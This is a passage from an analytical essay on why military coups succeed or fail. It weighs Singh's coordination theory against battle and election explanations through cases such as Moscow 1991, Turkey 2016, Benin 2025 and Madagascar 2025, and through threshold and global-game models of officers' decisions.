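| Moscow, August 1991 | Success | Success | Success judging by rank, failure judging by messages | Failure |
| Venezuela, 1992 | Unclear | Success | Failure | Failure |
| Turkey, July 2016 | Failure | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| Benin, December 2025 | Failure | Failure | Failure | Failure |

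Most of these cases illustrate Singh's idea without testing it. In Ghana in 1972, for example, Lieutenant Colonel Acheampong, whom Akuffo later removed, announced on the radio that the army had taken power and that Prime Minister Kofi Busia was dismissed (GhanaWeb, 2020). The airport closed to incoming flights, and telephone and telegram links with the outside world stopped working. Acheampong's claim was confident and widely broadcast, and it went unanswered. Busia was in no position to contradict it at home because he was in London for medical treatment, according to the BBC's *1972*.

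But the plotters also had military force behind them. The CIA noted at the time that Acheampong's main collaborators were three majors, each second in command of an important unit in the Accra area. Other officers shared their grievances. Busia had cut the army's budget by 10 percent and abolished the officers' vehicle allowance, and the army had to cancel major exercises, according to *The second Ghana coup, 1972*. Either explanation would therefore have predicted Acheampong's success.

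The Moscow case is more useful because the plotters should have won. They held the top commands, which Singh's account, like the others, treats as an advantage. Singh can explain their defeat only by the messages sent during the coup. Orbach calls the messages from Yeltsin's camp a campaign of misinformation. If so, the defenders were making their own victory look settled, and their most important audience was the plotters.

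The plotters never gave the order to storm the parliament, so nobody knows whether the troops would have obeyed. If most would have refused out of conviction, the plotters judged correctly and the election explanation is right. If most would have obeyed, a false belief decided the outcome, and only the coordination explanation can account for it. The case is strong evidence against explaining coups by military strength, but weaker evidence for choosing between the other two explanations.

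Venezuela in 1992 looks like the clearest case for Singh. As Beth Rabinowitz summarises him in The Strategy Bridge, Hugo Chávez's attempt against President Pérez had widespread support but failed because the plotters conveyed a garbled message. This would be strong evidence against the election explanation if the support was among officers. If it was mostly among the public, the case shows only that the public does not decide coups, which both Luttwak and Singh would accept. Knowing that a coup failed may also lead analysts to judge its message garbled. Rawlings's broadcast of June 1979 was a plea to officers, delivered in what allAfrica calls a shrill voice, and would probably have been cited as bad messaging if he had lost.

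### Turkey and the president on the telephone

On the night of 15 July 2016, the Turkish plotters seized the public broadcasting station and put out a statement in the name of a "Peace at Home Council". Just after midnight, President Erdoğan appeared on the news channel CNN Türk by phone video call and told people to go out into the squares. By morning the attempt had collapsed.

Orbach thinks this counts against Singh. He argues that the plotters did just what Singh would have recommended when they took a major station, broadcast to the nation and tried to present the coup as finished, and that it did not help them. He finds Singh's emphasis on the broadcast a little dated, because a single broadcast no longer settles anything in a country with many television and radio channels, the internet, and foreign stations that plotters cannot reach. Rabinowitz makes a similar objection, pointing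 out that the plotters at one time or another held CNN Türk and the newspaper Hürriyet as well as the state broadcaster.

Singh argues that the plotters did this badly. He told On the Media that they had a newsreader deliver their statement, which lacked credibility, and that nobody knew who was behind it. They also entered CNN Türk only after Erdoğan had appeared on it. Esen and Gumuscu confirm that the plotters named no leader, unlike those in previous Turkish coups, and raided the network too late. The plotters seem to have understood the problem. Somebody called the headquarters of two opposition parties from the office of the chief of the general staff to say that the army was acting on orders from the military chain of command. But the chief, General Akar, was the plotters' prisoner and had refused to support them, and most of the plotters were colonels and brigadier generals.

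So Orbach is wrong that the plotters followed Singh's advice, but right that it has become hard to follow. Singh concedes that plotters once had to take only the main broadcasting facility and now face satellite and cable as well. Luttwak, whose explanation is otherwise very different, came to agree. According to the page on him, a reviewer of the revised edition of his handbook, quoted by its publisher, says Luttwak observes that plotters in the internet age must control more than the central television station.

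Orbach concludes that neither side can now expect to silence the other, and that coups are becoming more like election campaigns, in which each side needs allies in the media. The comparison does not quite hold, because election candidates argue about who deserves to win, while each side in the contest Orbach describes tries to prove that the struggle is already decided in its favour. Singh said that was what they were doing all along. If officers tend to stay loyal when the news is contradictory, the spread of media channels should also have made coups much harder. Yet most of the recent attempts that Singh listed in 2022 succeeded, so in some countries plotters either still silence the other side or succeed without doing so.

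Orbach also points to the crowds in Turkey, where thousands of people stood in front of tanks, although Singh holds that street demonstrations are unlikely to stop a coup. The governing party's office in Mamak, a district of Ankara, reached 105,000 members by text message and social media within half an hour, and the tanks at the army base there never left. Officials told the imams of more than 86,000 mosques to recite a prayer that traditionally announces funerals, and most did so over their loudspeakers. Unlike the text messages, the loudspeakers and the crowds were public.

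Part of what the crowds did was obstruction, which supports the battle explanation. Local authorities in Istanbul alone sent out six thousand trucks and earthmovers to block roads, helipads and communications sites. But Esen and Gumuscu argue that the resistance also undermined the plotters' morale and possibly led many cautious officers not to join. *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat* models protests as a public signal that helps members of the elite coordinate. In the model, the elite overreacts to protests because they are public. The model concerns protests that encourage a coup, but a crowd defending a president could presumably send the opposite signal. On this reading, Singh was wrong to dismiss crowds, though they matter because of what officers infer from them, which fits his account.

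The plotters' forces killed 173 civilians and 62 police officers, but only five soldiers on the government's side died. Even in what was by far the bloodiest coup in Turkish history, soldiers rarely fought each other, as we would expect from Singh's interviews with officers.

This evidence doesn't distinguish between the three explanations, because all of them predict failure. The plotters had not captured the president, the senior commanders opposed them, and all three opposition parties in parliament denounced them. The failure would help more in choosing between the explanations if the plotters had started with a lot of support. An early analysis by War on the Rocks (2016) found that the plot was relatively large and drew on many parts of the armed forces, although the first reports had described a small group. The government later arrested 151 of the country's 358 generals and admirals,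 but the purge was so wide that an arrest is weak evidence of what an officer did that night.

### Benin, December 2025

The Beninese plotters avoided the mistake that Singh blamed the Turkish plotters for. On 7 December 2025 soldiers appeared on state television, said they had removed President Patrice Talon, and named Lieutenant Colonel Pascal Tigri as the new leader, according to Arise News' *Understanding Benin’s Failed Coup Attempt*. They called themselves the Military Committee for Refoundation, but they made their pledge in the name of "the army", as quoted in Al Jazeera's *Benin’s President Patrice Talon says coup attempt thwarted* (2025). Tigri was a lieutenant colonel, as Acheampong was in 1972, and made nearly the same claim.

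The difference was the president. The plotters had gone to Talon's residence first, as Luttwak would advise, and the Republican Guard had fought them off. Acheampong dismissed a prime minister who was thousands of kilometres away, whereas Talon was free, in the country, and on television the same day to say that things were under control, as reported in DW's *Benin* (2025). The interior minister spoke of "a small group of soldiers" who had launched a mutiny, while the armed forces and their leadership kept control, in the words given by Al Jazeera's *Benin’s foiled coup* (2025). Each side, in other words, claimed to be speaking for the army, and only the government could produce its commanders. (Arise News also mentions a sudden shutdown of radio and television in Cotonou, which would have stopped the plotters from repeating their claim as much as it stopped anybody from denying it.)

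Foreign help complicates the case, as it did in Gabon in 1964, because it could mean that the plotters lost to a stronger force. Nigeria sent fighter jets and ground troops at the government's request, and France supplied intelligence. But in the government's version, which ThePrint relays, soldiers had driven the plotters out of the television station and surrounded them at the Togbin base before the air strikes there. If that is accurate, the broadcast had failed before the bombing began, although some officers may have guessed that help was coming.

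Talon said eleven days later that no significant part of the army had joined, and that the leaders had recruited young trainee soldiers, according to AFP's *Benin president says bulk of military not behind failed coup* (2025). He had a strong incentive to say so. Even if he is right, we do not know whether officers stayed away because they preferred Talon or because they could see that he was still president.

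### What officers find believable

Singh's account of "making a fact" does not explain why the same claim convinces officers in one army but not in another. Orbach's cases from Germany and Japan weaken the account most on this point, because in both, what officers could believe depended on an ideology.

On 20 July 1944, the German conspirators kept assuring colleagues that the whole army was behind them, but hardly anybody believed them after Goebbels announced that Hitler had survived. Orbach attributes this to a belief, shared by everyone on both sides, that a coup required Hitler's death, however badly the war was going.

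Orbach's argument is strongest if it claims only that Nazi ideology made Hitler's survival much more damaging to the plot than an ordinary leader's survival would have been. Erdoğan and Talon also ruined the plotters' claims by surviving, without a cult like Hitler's, and the theory already covers this because a living leader can deny that he has fallen. But Orbach can answer that many leaders have survived coups and still lost power, as Busia did while he was in London. The conspirators against Hitler might have succeeded if he had been merely unreachable, and Orbach allows that they might have isolated him for long enough if they had captured the radio stations.

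The rebels in Japan in February 1936 had an additional difficulty. They said they were only freeing the emperor from traitorous advisers, so they could never announce a victory over him, and their claim to be his true servants was believable only while he stayed silent. Emperors usually did stay silent about daily government, which may be why the rising looked promising in its first hours. Hirohito could end it without a radio station because he gave his order to the generals, who controlled the army. The generals still took three days because they wanted to avoid a violent showdown in central Tokyo.

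Orbach concludes that Singh is wrong about ideology and about civilians. Singh has a good reply on civilians, because Orbach himself summarizes the book as arguing that they do not really matter in a coup unless they can strongly influence officers. An emperor whom officers think divine clearly fits that exception. Yeltsin was also a civilian, and Singh gives him a whole chapter. But the exception has no stated limits. An observer in Tokyo could have predicted the outcome only by knowing what Japanese officers believed about the throne, and a coordination game does not supply that knowledge.

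On ideology, Singh can fall back on the example of the sceptical general, who has to consider what his colleagues believe, whatever he believes himself. This preserves the coordination explanation but means giving up the stronger claim that ideology does not matter. Ideology can determine which claims are worth making and who can refute them. On this point, Anderson fairly objects that game theory comes second, after an understanding of what a particular society regards as legitimate.

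### Loyalty and legitimacy

Rabinowitz objects more directly that loyalty prevailed over the plotters' messages in Lieutenant Arthur's 1967 coup attempt. Singh says those messages created a "fog of coup". If they had confused officers as much as he thinks, the middle-ranking officers who arrested the plotters should have stayed at home or joined the coup.

The failure was easy to predict from the number of soldiers, since 120 men cannot hold down an army. Before the coup failed, Lieutenant Moses Yeboah and his men killed Kotoka, by then a lieutenant general and a member of the ruling council, after heavy fighting, according to EAUMF's *NLC member Lt. Gen. Emmanuel Kotoka killed in coup attempt*. A military tribunal later condemned Arthur and Yeboah, who were executed.

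In Singh's defence, the broadcast reached a wide audience and went unanswered for a while, but it gave officers little reason to believe the plotters had won. The speaker was a lieutenant, and he reported heavy fighting, which officers would not expect from a side that had already won. Confusion also deters only people who keep their distance, and anyone who went to look could see how few plotters there were. That explains why the arrests succeeded, but not why those particular officers went to look when their seniors did not. Loyalty is a good explanation for that.

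It is less clear what they were loyal to. The ruling council had taken power in a coup only fourteen months earlier, so they were hardly defending the constitution. They may have felt loyal to their commanders or been angry about Kotoka, as Rabinowitz suggests, or they may have thought, as Singh suggests, that a lieutenant with one squadron was bound to lose. Only the officers' own accounts could show which motives they had, and officers who ended up on the winning side have an interest in saying they acted out of loyalty.

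She argues more broadly that plotters may get access to a station, and find persuasive words, only where soldiers have already stopped regarding the government as legitimate. Messages would then accompany successful coups without doing much to cause them. She suggests that some of the failed coups against Rawlings in his first years in power, which Singh does not examine, collapsed because he was popular.

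One of these attempts, in 1983, failed even though the plotters captured the Accra radio station and announced that "revolutionary fighters" had disbanded the ruling council. The government retook the station and regained control, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Ghanaian council survives apparent coup attempt*. Rawlings's popularity may have been the reason. The broadcast was also poor by Singh's standards. It called for the arrest of ten officers, including the commander of the army, which revealed that he was still free and opposed the coup.

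Singh doubts that public attitudes are a good guide to coups, but his example does not refute Rabinowitz's claim. In a passage quoted by Blattman, he criticised a 2014 forecast that Lesotho's army was unlikely to intervene because most citizens supported democracy. Within months the prime minister had fled to South Africa, saying that the army had overthrown him. But the forecast relied on citizens' views of military rule in general, while Rabinowitz's claim is about how soldiers regard the government they serve. The Lesotho case is also evidence about whether someone attempts a coup rather than whether it succeeds, and the attempt there appears to have failed.

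Legitimacy and expectations are hard to separate. An officer who knows that the president is popular with the troops will expect them to defend him, and will hesitate to join a coup even if he detests the president. Rabinowitz and Singh would then predict the same behavior. Their predictions differ when a government is widely despised but looks secure, or is well liked but seems to have fallen already. If Rabinowitz is right, officers should move against the first and fight for the second, and if Singh is right they should do the opposite. Ghana in 1967 is too unclear to serve as an example of either.

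## Bandwagons, defection cascades and the strength of the government

An army has dozens of commanders, and many of them can wait to see what the others do, as the men of Burma Camp did in 1981. A coup can therefore grow, stall or collapse, and a government may survive the loss of some units but not of others.

Social scientists use two main kinds of model to study bandwagons and defection cascades. In threshold models, people decide one after another and can see who has already moved. In global games, they all decide at once, and each has a slightly wrong estimate of how strong the government is.

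### Bandwagons and cascades

An officer bandwagons when he joins a side because it seems likely to win, regardless of which side he prefers. In a defection cascade, each unit that changes sides leads the next to do the same. Bandwagoning often produces a cascade, but either can happen without the other. If a convincing broadcast brings over every garrison at once, the officers may all be bandwagoning, but no garrison's defection caused another's. A cascade can happen without bandwagoning if every garrison already wants the president gone and each defects once earlier defections have made it safe.

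In an informational cascade, by contrast, people copy others who they think know something. Suppose that a coup will succeed only if the plotters have captured the president, which seems as likely as not. Each commander has a separate tip about this that is right two times in three. The commanders announce their choices one at a time, and each follows his own tip if the evidence is evenly balanced. The first two have heard that the plotters hold the president, so they join. The third has heard that the president is free. But he can infer the first two tips from what those commanders did, so he counts two tips against one, puts the chance of capture at two in three, and joins too. Everyone after him reasons the same way. The whole army's choice therefore depends on the first two tips, which are both wrong one time in nine.

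In an informational cascade, the first regiments to join a coup matter only as evidence of what their commanders know. In a defection cascade, they also matter because each regiment that joins makes the coup more likely to succeed. If the third commander learned that the plotters had bribed the first two, an informational cascade would stop, because the bribed commanders' choices would not be evidence about the president. A defection cascade could continue, because the first two regiments' tanks would still be in the street. Real coups probably involve both kinds of cascade.

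### Ten commanders

The standard model of a chain like this comes from the sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), which defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. His main example is a crowd of a hundred people deciding whether to riot, and the same arithmetic applies to ten commanders deciding whether to join a coup.

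Suppose ten commanders will each join a coup once a certain number of others have, and that these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The commander with threshold 0 moves first, which brings in the one with threshold 1, and those two bring in the one with threshold 2. This continues until all ten have joined.

If the second commander's threshold is 2 instead of 1, the first commander still rebels. But two commanders are now waiting for two others to join, and they see only one, so the coup ends with a single rebel.

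If *n* commanders have joined, the total in the next round is the number of commanders whose threshold is *n* or lower, and the process ends when the total stops changing. The total rises one at a time from 1 to 10 in the first army and stays at 1 in the second.

The thresholds in the two armies add up to 45 and 46, so a survey of officers would find almost no difference between them. Granovetter concluded from his crowds that it is hazardous to infer what people want from what a group does. Newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a "demented troublemaker", although 99 of the hundred people are the same in both. This is a problem for the election explanation, because an army that joins a coup unanimously may have had only one eager officer, and an army that stays loyal might have revolted if one officer had been slightly more willing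 to join.

The second army also shows how a bluff can work. Suppose the lone rebel seizes a radio station and announces that two units have risen. The two commanders who were waiting for two others believe him and join, which makes three. The man who needs three then follows, and eventually all ten are in revolt. The announcement was false when he made it, but it led to a larger revolt than the one he claimed. This is an example of "making a fact", though plotters usually claim more.

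A government can use the same arithmetic to stop a coup. If it arrests the fifth commander in the first army, whose threshold is 4, the coup stops at four units, because the next commander needs to see five. The fifth commander would not have started the coup, and nobody would have thought him especially disloyal.

Neither side knows the thresholds, and neither does an analyst, who can always find a set that fits what happened. These models became very popular anyway. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, counts them among the most influential ideas in the debate over the Arab Spring uprisings.

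Real armies may also be less fragile than the example. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior can make cascades less sensitive to such small differences, and so more predictable. In the second army, suppose that each of the two men with threshold 2 has a one in ten chance, in any hour, of moving one step early. The chance that at least one does so within six hours is above 70 percent, and then the other eight follow. In this example the gap in the thresholds usually delays the cascade rather than stopping it, although the delay may be enough for the government to survive.

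### Hidden preferences

The economist Timur Kuran developed the idea in 1991 to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everybody, including the people who took part. People under a repressive government hide their real opinions and express safer ones until enough others have spoken out to make honesty safe, so nobody can tell how close the society is to revolt. Open opposition can grow from a tiny group to most of the population within days, although few people have changed their minds.

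*Transparency, Protest, and Autocratic Instability* groups Kuran with writers who argue that a citizen's willingness to protest depends on the willingness of others. Large protests can force a ruler to give way, while smaller ones may end in violent repression.

Officers have even more reason than civilians to hide their views, since a careless remark can end in a court martial. But in Kuran's revolutions most of those who join late are relieved to be able to say what they already thought, whereas Singh's officers may dislike the side they join. The press reports both in the same way, and both may produce the same sequence of defections on the night. A Kuran cascade is also compatible with the election explanation, because the winning side did have more supporters, who had been afraid to say so.

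### Madagascar, October 2025

Events in Madagascar in 2025 looked very much like a defection cascade. Protests over water and electricity shortages began on 25 September and grew into calls for President Andry Rajoelina to step down. On 11 October Colonel Michaël Randrianirina, who commanded the elite army unit CAPSAT, called on the security forces in a video to stop repressing the protesters. The video circulated widely, according to allAfrica's *Un an après, le basculement du 11 octobre 2025 divise encore* (2026). Dozens of soldiers then left their barracks and escorted thousands of protesters into a square in the capital that the authorities had kept closed.

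On Sunday CAPSAT claimed to control the entire military, as Connor reported in *Elite army unit turns on President Rajoelina* (2025), and named a general to head the army. A unit of the gendarmerie, the paramilitary force that had been policing the protests, broke with the government the same day and said it was coordinating with CAPSAT, according to Reuters' *Madagascar president warns of coup attempt as more soldiers join protests* (2025). Rajoelina left the country that day on a French military aircraft, according to allAfrica's *A Year After Madagascar's Gen Z Protests and Rajoelina's Ouster* (2026). The military installed Randrianirina as president, and he promised elections within two years.

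The gendarmes justified their decision by saying that their force existed to protect people and "not to defend the interests of a few individuals". They may well have meant it, but they had already policed the protests for more than two weeks, and the shortages were no worse on Sunday than on Friday. The difference was that an elite unit had openly refused to go on, so it is more likely that the gendarmes were responding to that refusal than that the timing was a coincidence.

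The timing does not show what kind of chain it was. The gendarmes may have sympathised with the protesters all along, as Kuran would suggest, or they may have concluded that the president was finished. They may also have feared a fight with the army, since CAPSAT said that gendarmes had killed one of its soldiers on Saturday. Every officer could remember that CAPSAT had been on the winning side in the coup of 2009, when it helped Rajoelina himself take power.

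The top commanders did little to stop the cascade. The president's office said on Saturday that he and the prime minister were "fully in control of the nation's affairs", but on Sunday the defence ministry and the general staff declined to comment to Reuters. In Benin two months later, the government could show that its commanders still supported it, and the attempt failed.

### How strong is the government?

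Granovetter takes each person's threshold as given. In a global game, a method the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced in 1993, an officer instead decides whether to join a coup based on his beliefs about the government and the other officers.

The strength of the government, θ (theta), is the share of officers who must join the coup to bring it down. The government falls if the share joining is at least θ, so at θ = 0.3 it falls if at least 30 percent join. If θ is zero or less, it falls even if nobody joins, and if θ is above 1, it survives even if everybody does.

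An officer who joins a coup loses *c* whether or not it succeeds and gains 1 if it does, while an officer who stays out gets 0. *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) uses these payoffs for attacks on many kinds of regime, including a fixed exchange rate. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) estimates a similar game from coup data.

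Suppose *c* is 0.6 and everybody knows θ is 0.5. If all the officers join, each gets 0.4 and would do worse by staying out. If nobody joins, a lone rebel would get −0.6. Both patterns are equilibria, as in the two-officer game, and the same is true for any θ between 0 and 1.

Now suppose that nobody knows θ exactly. Each officer has his own estimate, which may be wrong by up to 0.05 in either direction, and cannot see anyone else's. Officers with low estimates are more willing to join, because they think the government is weak. Those whose estimates are at or below some cutoff join, and the rest stay out. The cutoff follows from the beliefs of an officer whose estimate equals it.

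This officer must be indifferent between joining and staying out. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability *p*, joining is worth *p* − *c* to him and staying out is worth 0. So *p* must equal *c*, which means he puts the chance of success at 60 percent.

He then has to guess how many others will join, which means guessing how many have lower estimates than his. If the true θ is 0.05 above his estimate, everybody else's estimate is higher than his and nobody else joins. If θ is 0.05 below it, everybody else's is lower and they all join. To him, every value of θ in between is equally likely, so the share joining is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1.

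The coup succeeds if that share is at least θ. When the estimates are precise, the officer on the cutoff knows that θ is very close to the tipping point, the highest strength at which the government still falls. Call the tipping point θ\*. A number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 is at least θ\* with probability 1 − θ\*. This is the probability of success, which has to equal *c*, so 1 − θ\* = *c*, and

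θ\* = 1 − *c*.

With *c* = 0.6, the government falls if its strength is 0.4 or less and survives otherwise. Baker and colleagues write this tipping point as *b*/(1 + *b*), where *b* is the gain from a successful coup divided by the loss from a failed one. Here the gain is 0.4 and the loss is 0.6, so *b* is 2/3 and the tipping point is again 0.4.

Under Lukyanov's formula, the cutoff in this example is an estimate of 0.39. The share of officers who join then depends on the government's true strength as follows.

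| True strength of the government | Share of officers who join | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 100% | Government falls |
| 0.38 | 60% | Government falls |
| 0.40 | 40% | Government falls, but only just |
| 0.42 | 20% | Government survives |
| 0.44 | 0% | Government survives |

A small difference in the government's strength changes what almost every officer does. The officers can also fail to get what they want. At a strength of 0.5, the coup would succeed if half of them joined, and each would gain 0.4 if all of them did, but nobody joins.

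The equilibrium in which everybody joins at a strength of 0.5 has disappeared because of officers with extreme estimates. An officer whose estimate is far enough below zero knows that the government will fall anyway, so he joins whatever the others do. An officer with a slightly higher estimate knows that some colleagues probably have estimates like that and will join, so he does better by joining too. The same reasoning then applies to the officer with the next higher estimate. At the other end, an officer who thinks that even a unanimous army would fail stays out, which discourages those with slightly lower estimates from joining. Both chains of reasoning stop at 0.39. This resembles a cascade, but it happens in the officers' reasoning before anyone has moved.

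### What moves the tipping point

Under this model, a coup may succeed in one year and fail in another against an equally strong government. If the cost of joining falls from 0.6 to 0.3, perhaps because the courts have become lenient, the tipping point rises from 0.4 to 0.7, and a government of strength 0.5 that would have survived now falls. The officers' politics matter too, because the more they would gain from the government's fall, the larger *b* is and the stronger the government they can bring down. A *b* of 1 gives a tipping point of 0.5 and a *b* of 2 gives one of 0.67. In the battle of the sexes, preferences matter only over a range of beliefs, whereas in this model they help to determine what the officers believe.

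The model leaves out the purge of bystanders, which in Capozza's account made officers hurry to choose a side, but it is easy to add. If an officer who stays out of a successful coup loses 0.5, joining is still worth *p* − 0.6 but staying out is worth −0.5*p*, so he is indifferent when *p* is 0.4 instead of 0.6. The tipping point for government strength rises from 0.4 to 0.6. A reputation for punishing neutrals therefore lets plotters defeat stronger governments, provided that those who do join feel safe.

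In Capozza's model, officers' influence depends on their arms, command and closeness to the centre of power, and extra numbers add nothing. One commander of a palace guard may matter more than fifty majors in the provinces, so θ is better understood as a share of influence in the capital than as a share of all officers.

Real people may not reason like this. Baker and colleagues cite a review of laboratory experiments that found only limited support for the predictions of global games. In another study, a model in which players think only a few steps ahead often explained their behaviour better. This is a problem for the result that only one equilibrium survives, which depends on a long chain of reasoning that starts with extreme estimates. An officer who follows only two or three steps of that chain will not get from "the government will fall by itself" to a cutoff of 0.39.

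### Governments that have survived

Everything so far assumes that the officers face the government for the first time. In *Coordination, Learning, and Coups*, Andrew Little asks what happens once the government has survived an attempt and is commonly known to be fairly strong.

In the earlier example, the government has a strength of 0.5 and the cost of joining is 0.6 relative to the gain. Nobody joins, and the government survives. Since it would have fallen at a strength of 0.4 or below, everybody now knows that it is stronger than that. Suppose the officers then grow angrier, and the relative cost falls to 0.3. This would be enough to bring down a new government of the same strength, because the tipping point would be 0.7. But no officer can now believe that this government will fall by itself, or that any colleague believes it, so the chain of reasoning that starts with very weak governments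 never begins. If each officer expects nobody else to move, he is right to stay at home, however angry he is.

Little's model also has equilibria in which coups happen later, so survival lowers a government's risk of a coup but doesn't remove it. The model may explain why new governments are especially prone to coups. It also implies that among governments that survived the early turmoil, the conditions that should predict a coup may have no clear effect. An analyst who sees a miserable army and an old government might therefore wrongly expect a coup.

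### Protests as news

A public event may break this silence. In *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat*, Casper and Tyson link the coordination problem among citizens who might protest against a leader to the one among members of the elite who might stage a coup against the same leader. A large protest reveals to the whole elite at once what thousands of citizens know about the government's weakness.

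A worked example shows how much the elite can overreact to such a public signal. Suppose that joining a coup costs 0.5 and that public reports put the government's strength at 0.5, with a typical error of about 0.3. Each officer's private estimate has a typical error of only 0.1. The tipping point is then 0.5. Now suppose a big protest lowers the public estimate to 0.4. Because private estimates are so much more accurate, an officer who is only trying to judge the government's strength should give the public estimate a weight of one eleventh, which lowers his own estimate by less than 0.01.

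If every officer kept to his old rule about when to join, the tipping point would rise only to about 0.51. But each officer knows that the others have also seen the protest, so he expects more of them to join and becomes readier to join himself, and the others know this too. After all these adjustments, the tipping point is about 0.57, a rise roughly eight times as large. The officers' response is reasonable because the protest tells them a lot about one another, even though it is poor evidence about the government.

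Casper and Tyson expected the effect to be stronger where the media are free, because more people see the protest and know that others have seen it. Their data on protests and coups support this. However, *Media Freedom in the Shadow of a Coup* (2021) points out that informed citizens may also protest to restore a ruler after a palace coup. A ruler at risk of a palace coup can therefore gain from a freer press.

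Koehler and Albrecht (2019), in *Revolutions and the Military*, identified 77 large uprisings against nondemocratic rulers between 1945 and 2014. They counted protests that drew more than 50,000 people or 3 percent of the population, included several social groups and generally lasted at least a week. There were 22 coup attempts during these uprisings, and all succeeded. This fits the idea that protest helps officers to coordinate. But officers can also wait to see whether a president is collapsing before they move, which may partly explain why every attempt succeeded.

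There was no coup in 55 of the uprisings, which is harder to reconcile with an elite that overreacts. Koehler and Albrecht draw on Little to explain this. Mass uprisings tend to happen under long-serving rulers, and officers have learned that such rulers are strong. Koehler and Albrecht argue that only senior commanders, who are in the crisis meetings together anyway, can usually overcome this belief. Madagascar fits the argument badly because the first to move was a colonel who spoke to a camera.

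### Defenders have to coordinate too

The models so far treat the government's strength as a fixed quantity, like the thickness of a wall. But much of it consists of people, who must also decide whether to stand by the government. A minister or a loyal brigade commander does not want to be the last one defending a president whom everyone else has abandoned. Tyson and Smith (2018), in *Dual-Layered Coordination and Political Instability*, put both groups into one model. They write about regimes and rebellions in general, but we can read their opponents as the plotters and their sympathisers, and their "adherents" as the loyalists. The government survives if

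w(θ, λ) + λE > R.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The underlying condition of the government, such as the state of the economy. Higher is better for it. |
| λ (lambda) | How much the defenders as a group weigh against the opponents as a group, in numbers or in power |
| w(θ, λ) | How large a rebellion the government could withstand if no defender lifted a finger. It rises with θ. |
| E | The share of defenders who actively support the government |
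| R | The share of opponents who rebel |

Suppose that w is 0.1, that the defenders weigh half as much as the opponents (λ = 0.5), and that 40 percent of the opponents rebel. If 80 percent of the defenders stand firm, the left side is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, which is more than 0.4, so the government survives. If only half of the defenders stand firm, the left side is 0.35 and the government falls. The economy and the rebellion are the same in both cases, but fewer defenders expected the others to hold in the second. The government is therefore weaker when its defenders expect it to fall.

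Opponents and defenders also react to each other. Harsher punishment of rebels keeps some opponents at home, and defenders become more willing to stand firm because they expect a smaller rebellion. Generous rewards for loyalty steady the defenders, which discourages rebels. Tyson and Smith therefore treat repression and rewards as substitutes. A government does better to reward its defenders when they strongly affect whether it survives, and to repress its opponents when its defenders matter little.

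In their model, news that everybody hears shifts the threshold for changing behaviour by exactly the same amount for insiders and outsiders. This is their most surprising result, because one might expect insiders, who know the government well, to react less.

Opponents and defenders base their decisions on the same tipping point in the government's strength, θ. An opponent rebels if he thinks it likely enough that θ is below the tipping point, and a defender stays loyal if he thinks it likely enough that θ is above it. The probability each group requires depends on its costs, which news does not change. So when public news raises the tipping point by 0.1, opponents will rebel, and defenders will desert, at estimates of θ up to 0.1 higher than before.

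Insiders therefore partly set aside what they know. A minister may have seen accounts showing that the state can pay its soldiers for another year. If television news reports that the treasury is empty, he still has to consider how the crowd and the garrisons will react, and he may prepare to leave. Tyson and Smith conclude that a leader cannot keep his own people loyal just by briefing them in private, but must convince his opponents as well. This agrees with Singh's explanation of why a president under threat should go on television.

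### Strength or belief

The models differ from Singh's account of what settles the outcome. In his account, several outcomes are possible, officers' expectations determine which one occurs, and plotters try to make their own victory the focal point. In a global game with good private information, each level of government strength has only one outcome. With a cost of 0.6, a government of strength 0.5 survives however well the plotters speak, and one of strength 0.3 falls even if the president speaks first.

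A broadcast matters in both accounts, but for different reasons. In a global game, it changes what officers think of the government's strength, and so what they expect their colleagues to think. A sensible officer would ignore a claim that the plotters would have made however strong the government was. For Singh, the claim works even if it reveals nothing about the government's strength, because it gives every officer the same expectation of what the others will do. The best evidence for his view would be an announcement that brought the army over even though every officer knew it was a bluff. The bluff in the ten-commander example is weaker evidence, because it worked only on men who believed it.

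The failed Moscow coup of 1991 seems to favour Singh's account, since the stronger side lost after it came to doubt its own strength. A defender of global games can answer that strength includes soldiers' willingness to shoot, so the plotters were weaker than they appeared from their numbers. But a defender could give the same answer whenever the side with more troops loses.

Tyson and Smith object that if a focal point gave everybody the same expectation, everybody would end up on the same side, yet some officers join coups and lose. A global game can produce such officers, such as the 20 percent who join against a government of strength 0.42. Tyson and Smith think that focal points apply where common knowledge is plausible, which it usually is not during political instability. Singh could reply that officers lack common knowledge at the start of a coup and that the plotters seize a radio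 station to create it.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because there is a single outcome only while public information is fairly poor. For a single outcome, Baker and colleagues require the typical error in private estimates of the government's strength to be no more than about 2.5 times the square of the typical error in public information, with both measured on the same scale as θ. A public error of 1 allows a private error of about 2.5, while a public error of 0.1 allows only about 0.025. If private estimates are less accurate than the condition requires, there can again be several equilibria, as there can when the defenders carry far more weight than the opponents.

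Tyson and Smith conclude from this that better public information improves an analyst's predictions only up to a point. Beyond that point, the officers have the same information, several outcomes become possible, and the analyst would also need to know which one the officers will settle on.

A coup may pass from one of these conditions to the other within hours. Before dawn, commanders have only rumours and a few telephone calls, and the government's strength may well decide what they do. Once a single trusted source has told the whole army what is happening, commanders' expectations of one another can matter more. If both sides broadcast contradictory accounts, public information stays poor and the government's strength should matter more. This happened in Turkey in 2016 and Benin in 2025, and both governments survived.

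Governments can also make the outcome less predictable by acting. Lukyanov examines a ruler who knows his own strength and can make an attack harder, for example by putting more police on the streets. People then try to infer his strength from the police presence. A heavy presence may suggest that he is confident enough to pay for it, or that he is afraid. In the model this brings back a range of equilibria, which differ in how much force people expect a confident ruler to display.

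To tell the two accounts apart, researchers would need a measure of government strength that does not depend on how the coup ended. Otherwise, every government that falls would count as weak. Baker and colleagues try to build such a measure from the observable characteristics of countries.

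## What the historical success rates measure

About half of coup attempts succeed, and the figure is similar in most of the lists that scholars have compiled. A measure of government strength should help to predict which attempts succeed. The overall success rate depends on what scholars count as an attempt and on which plotters choose to try, since those who expect to lose mostly don't.

### What counts as an attempt

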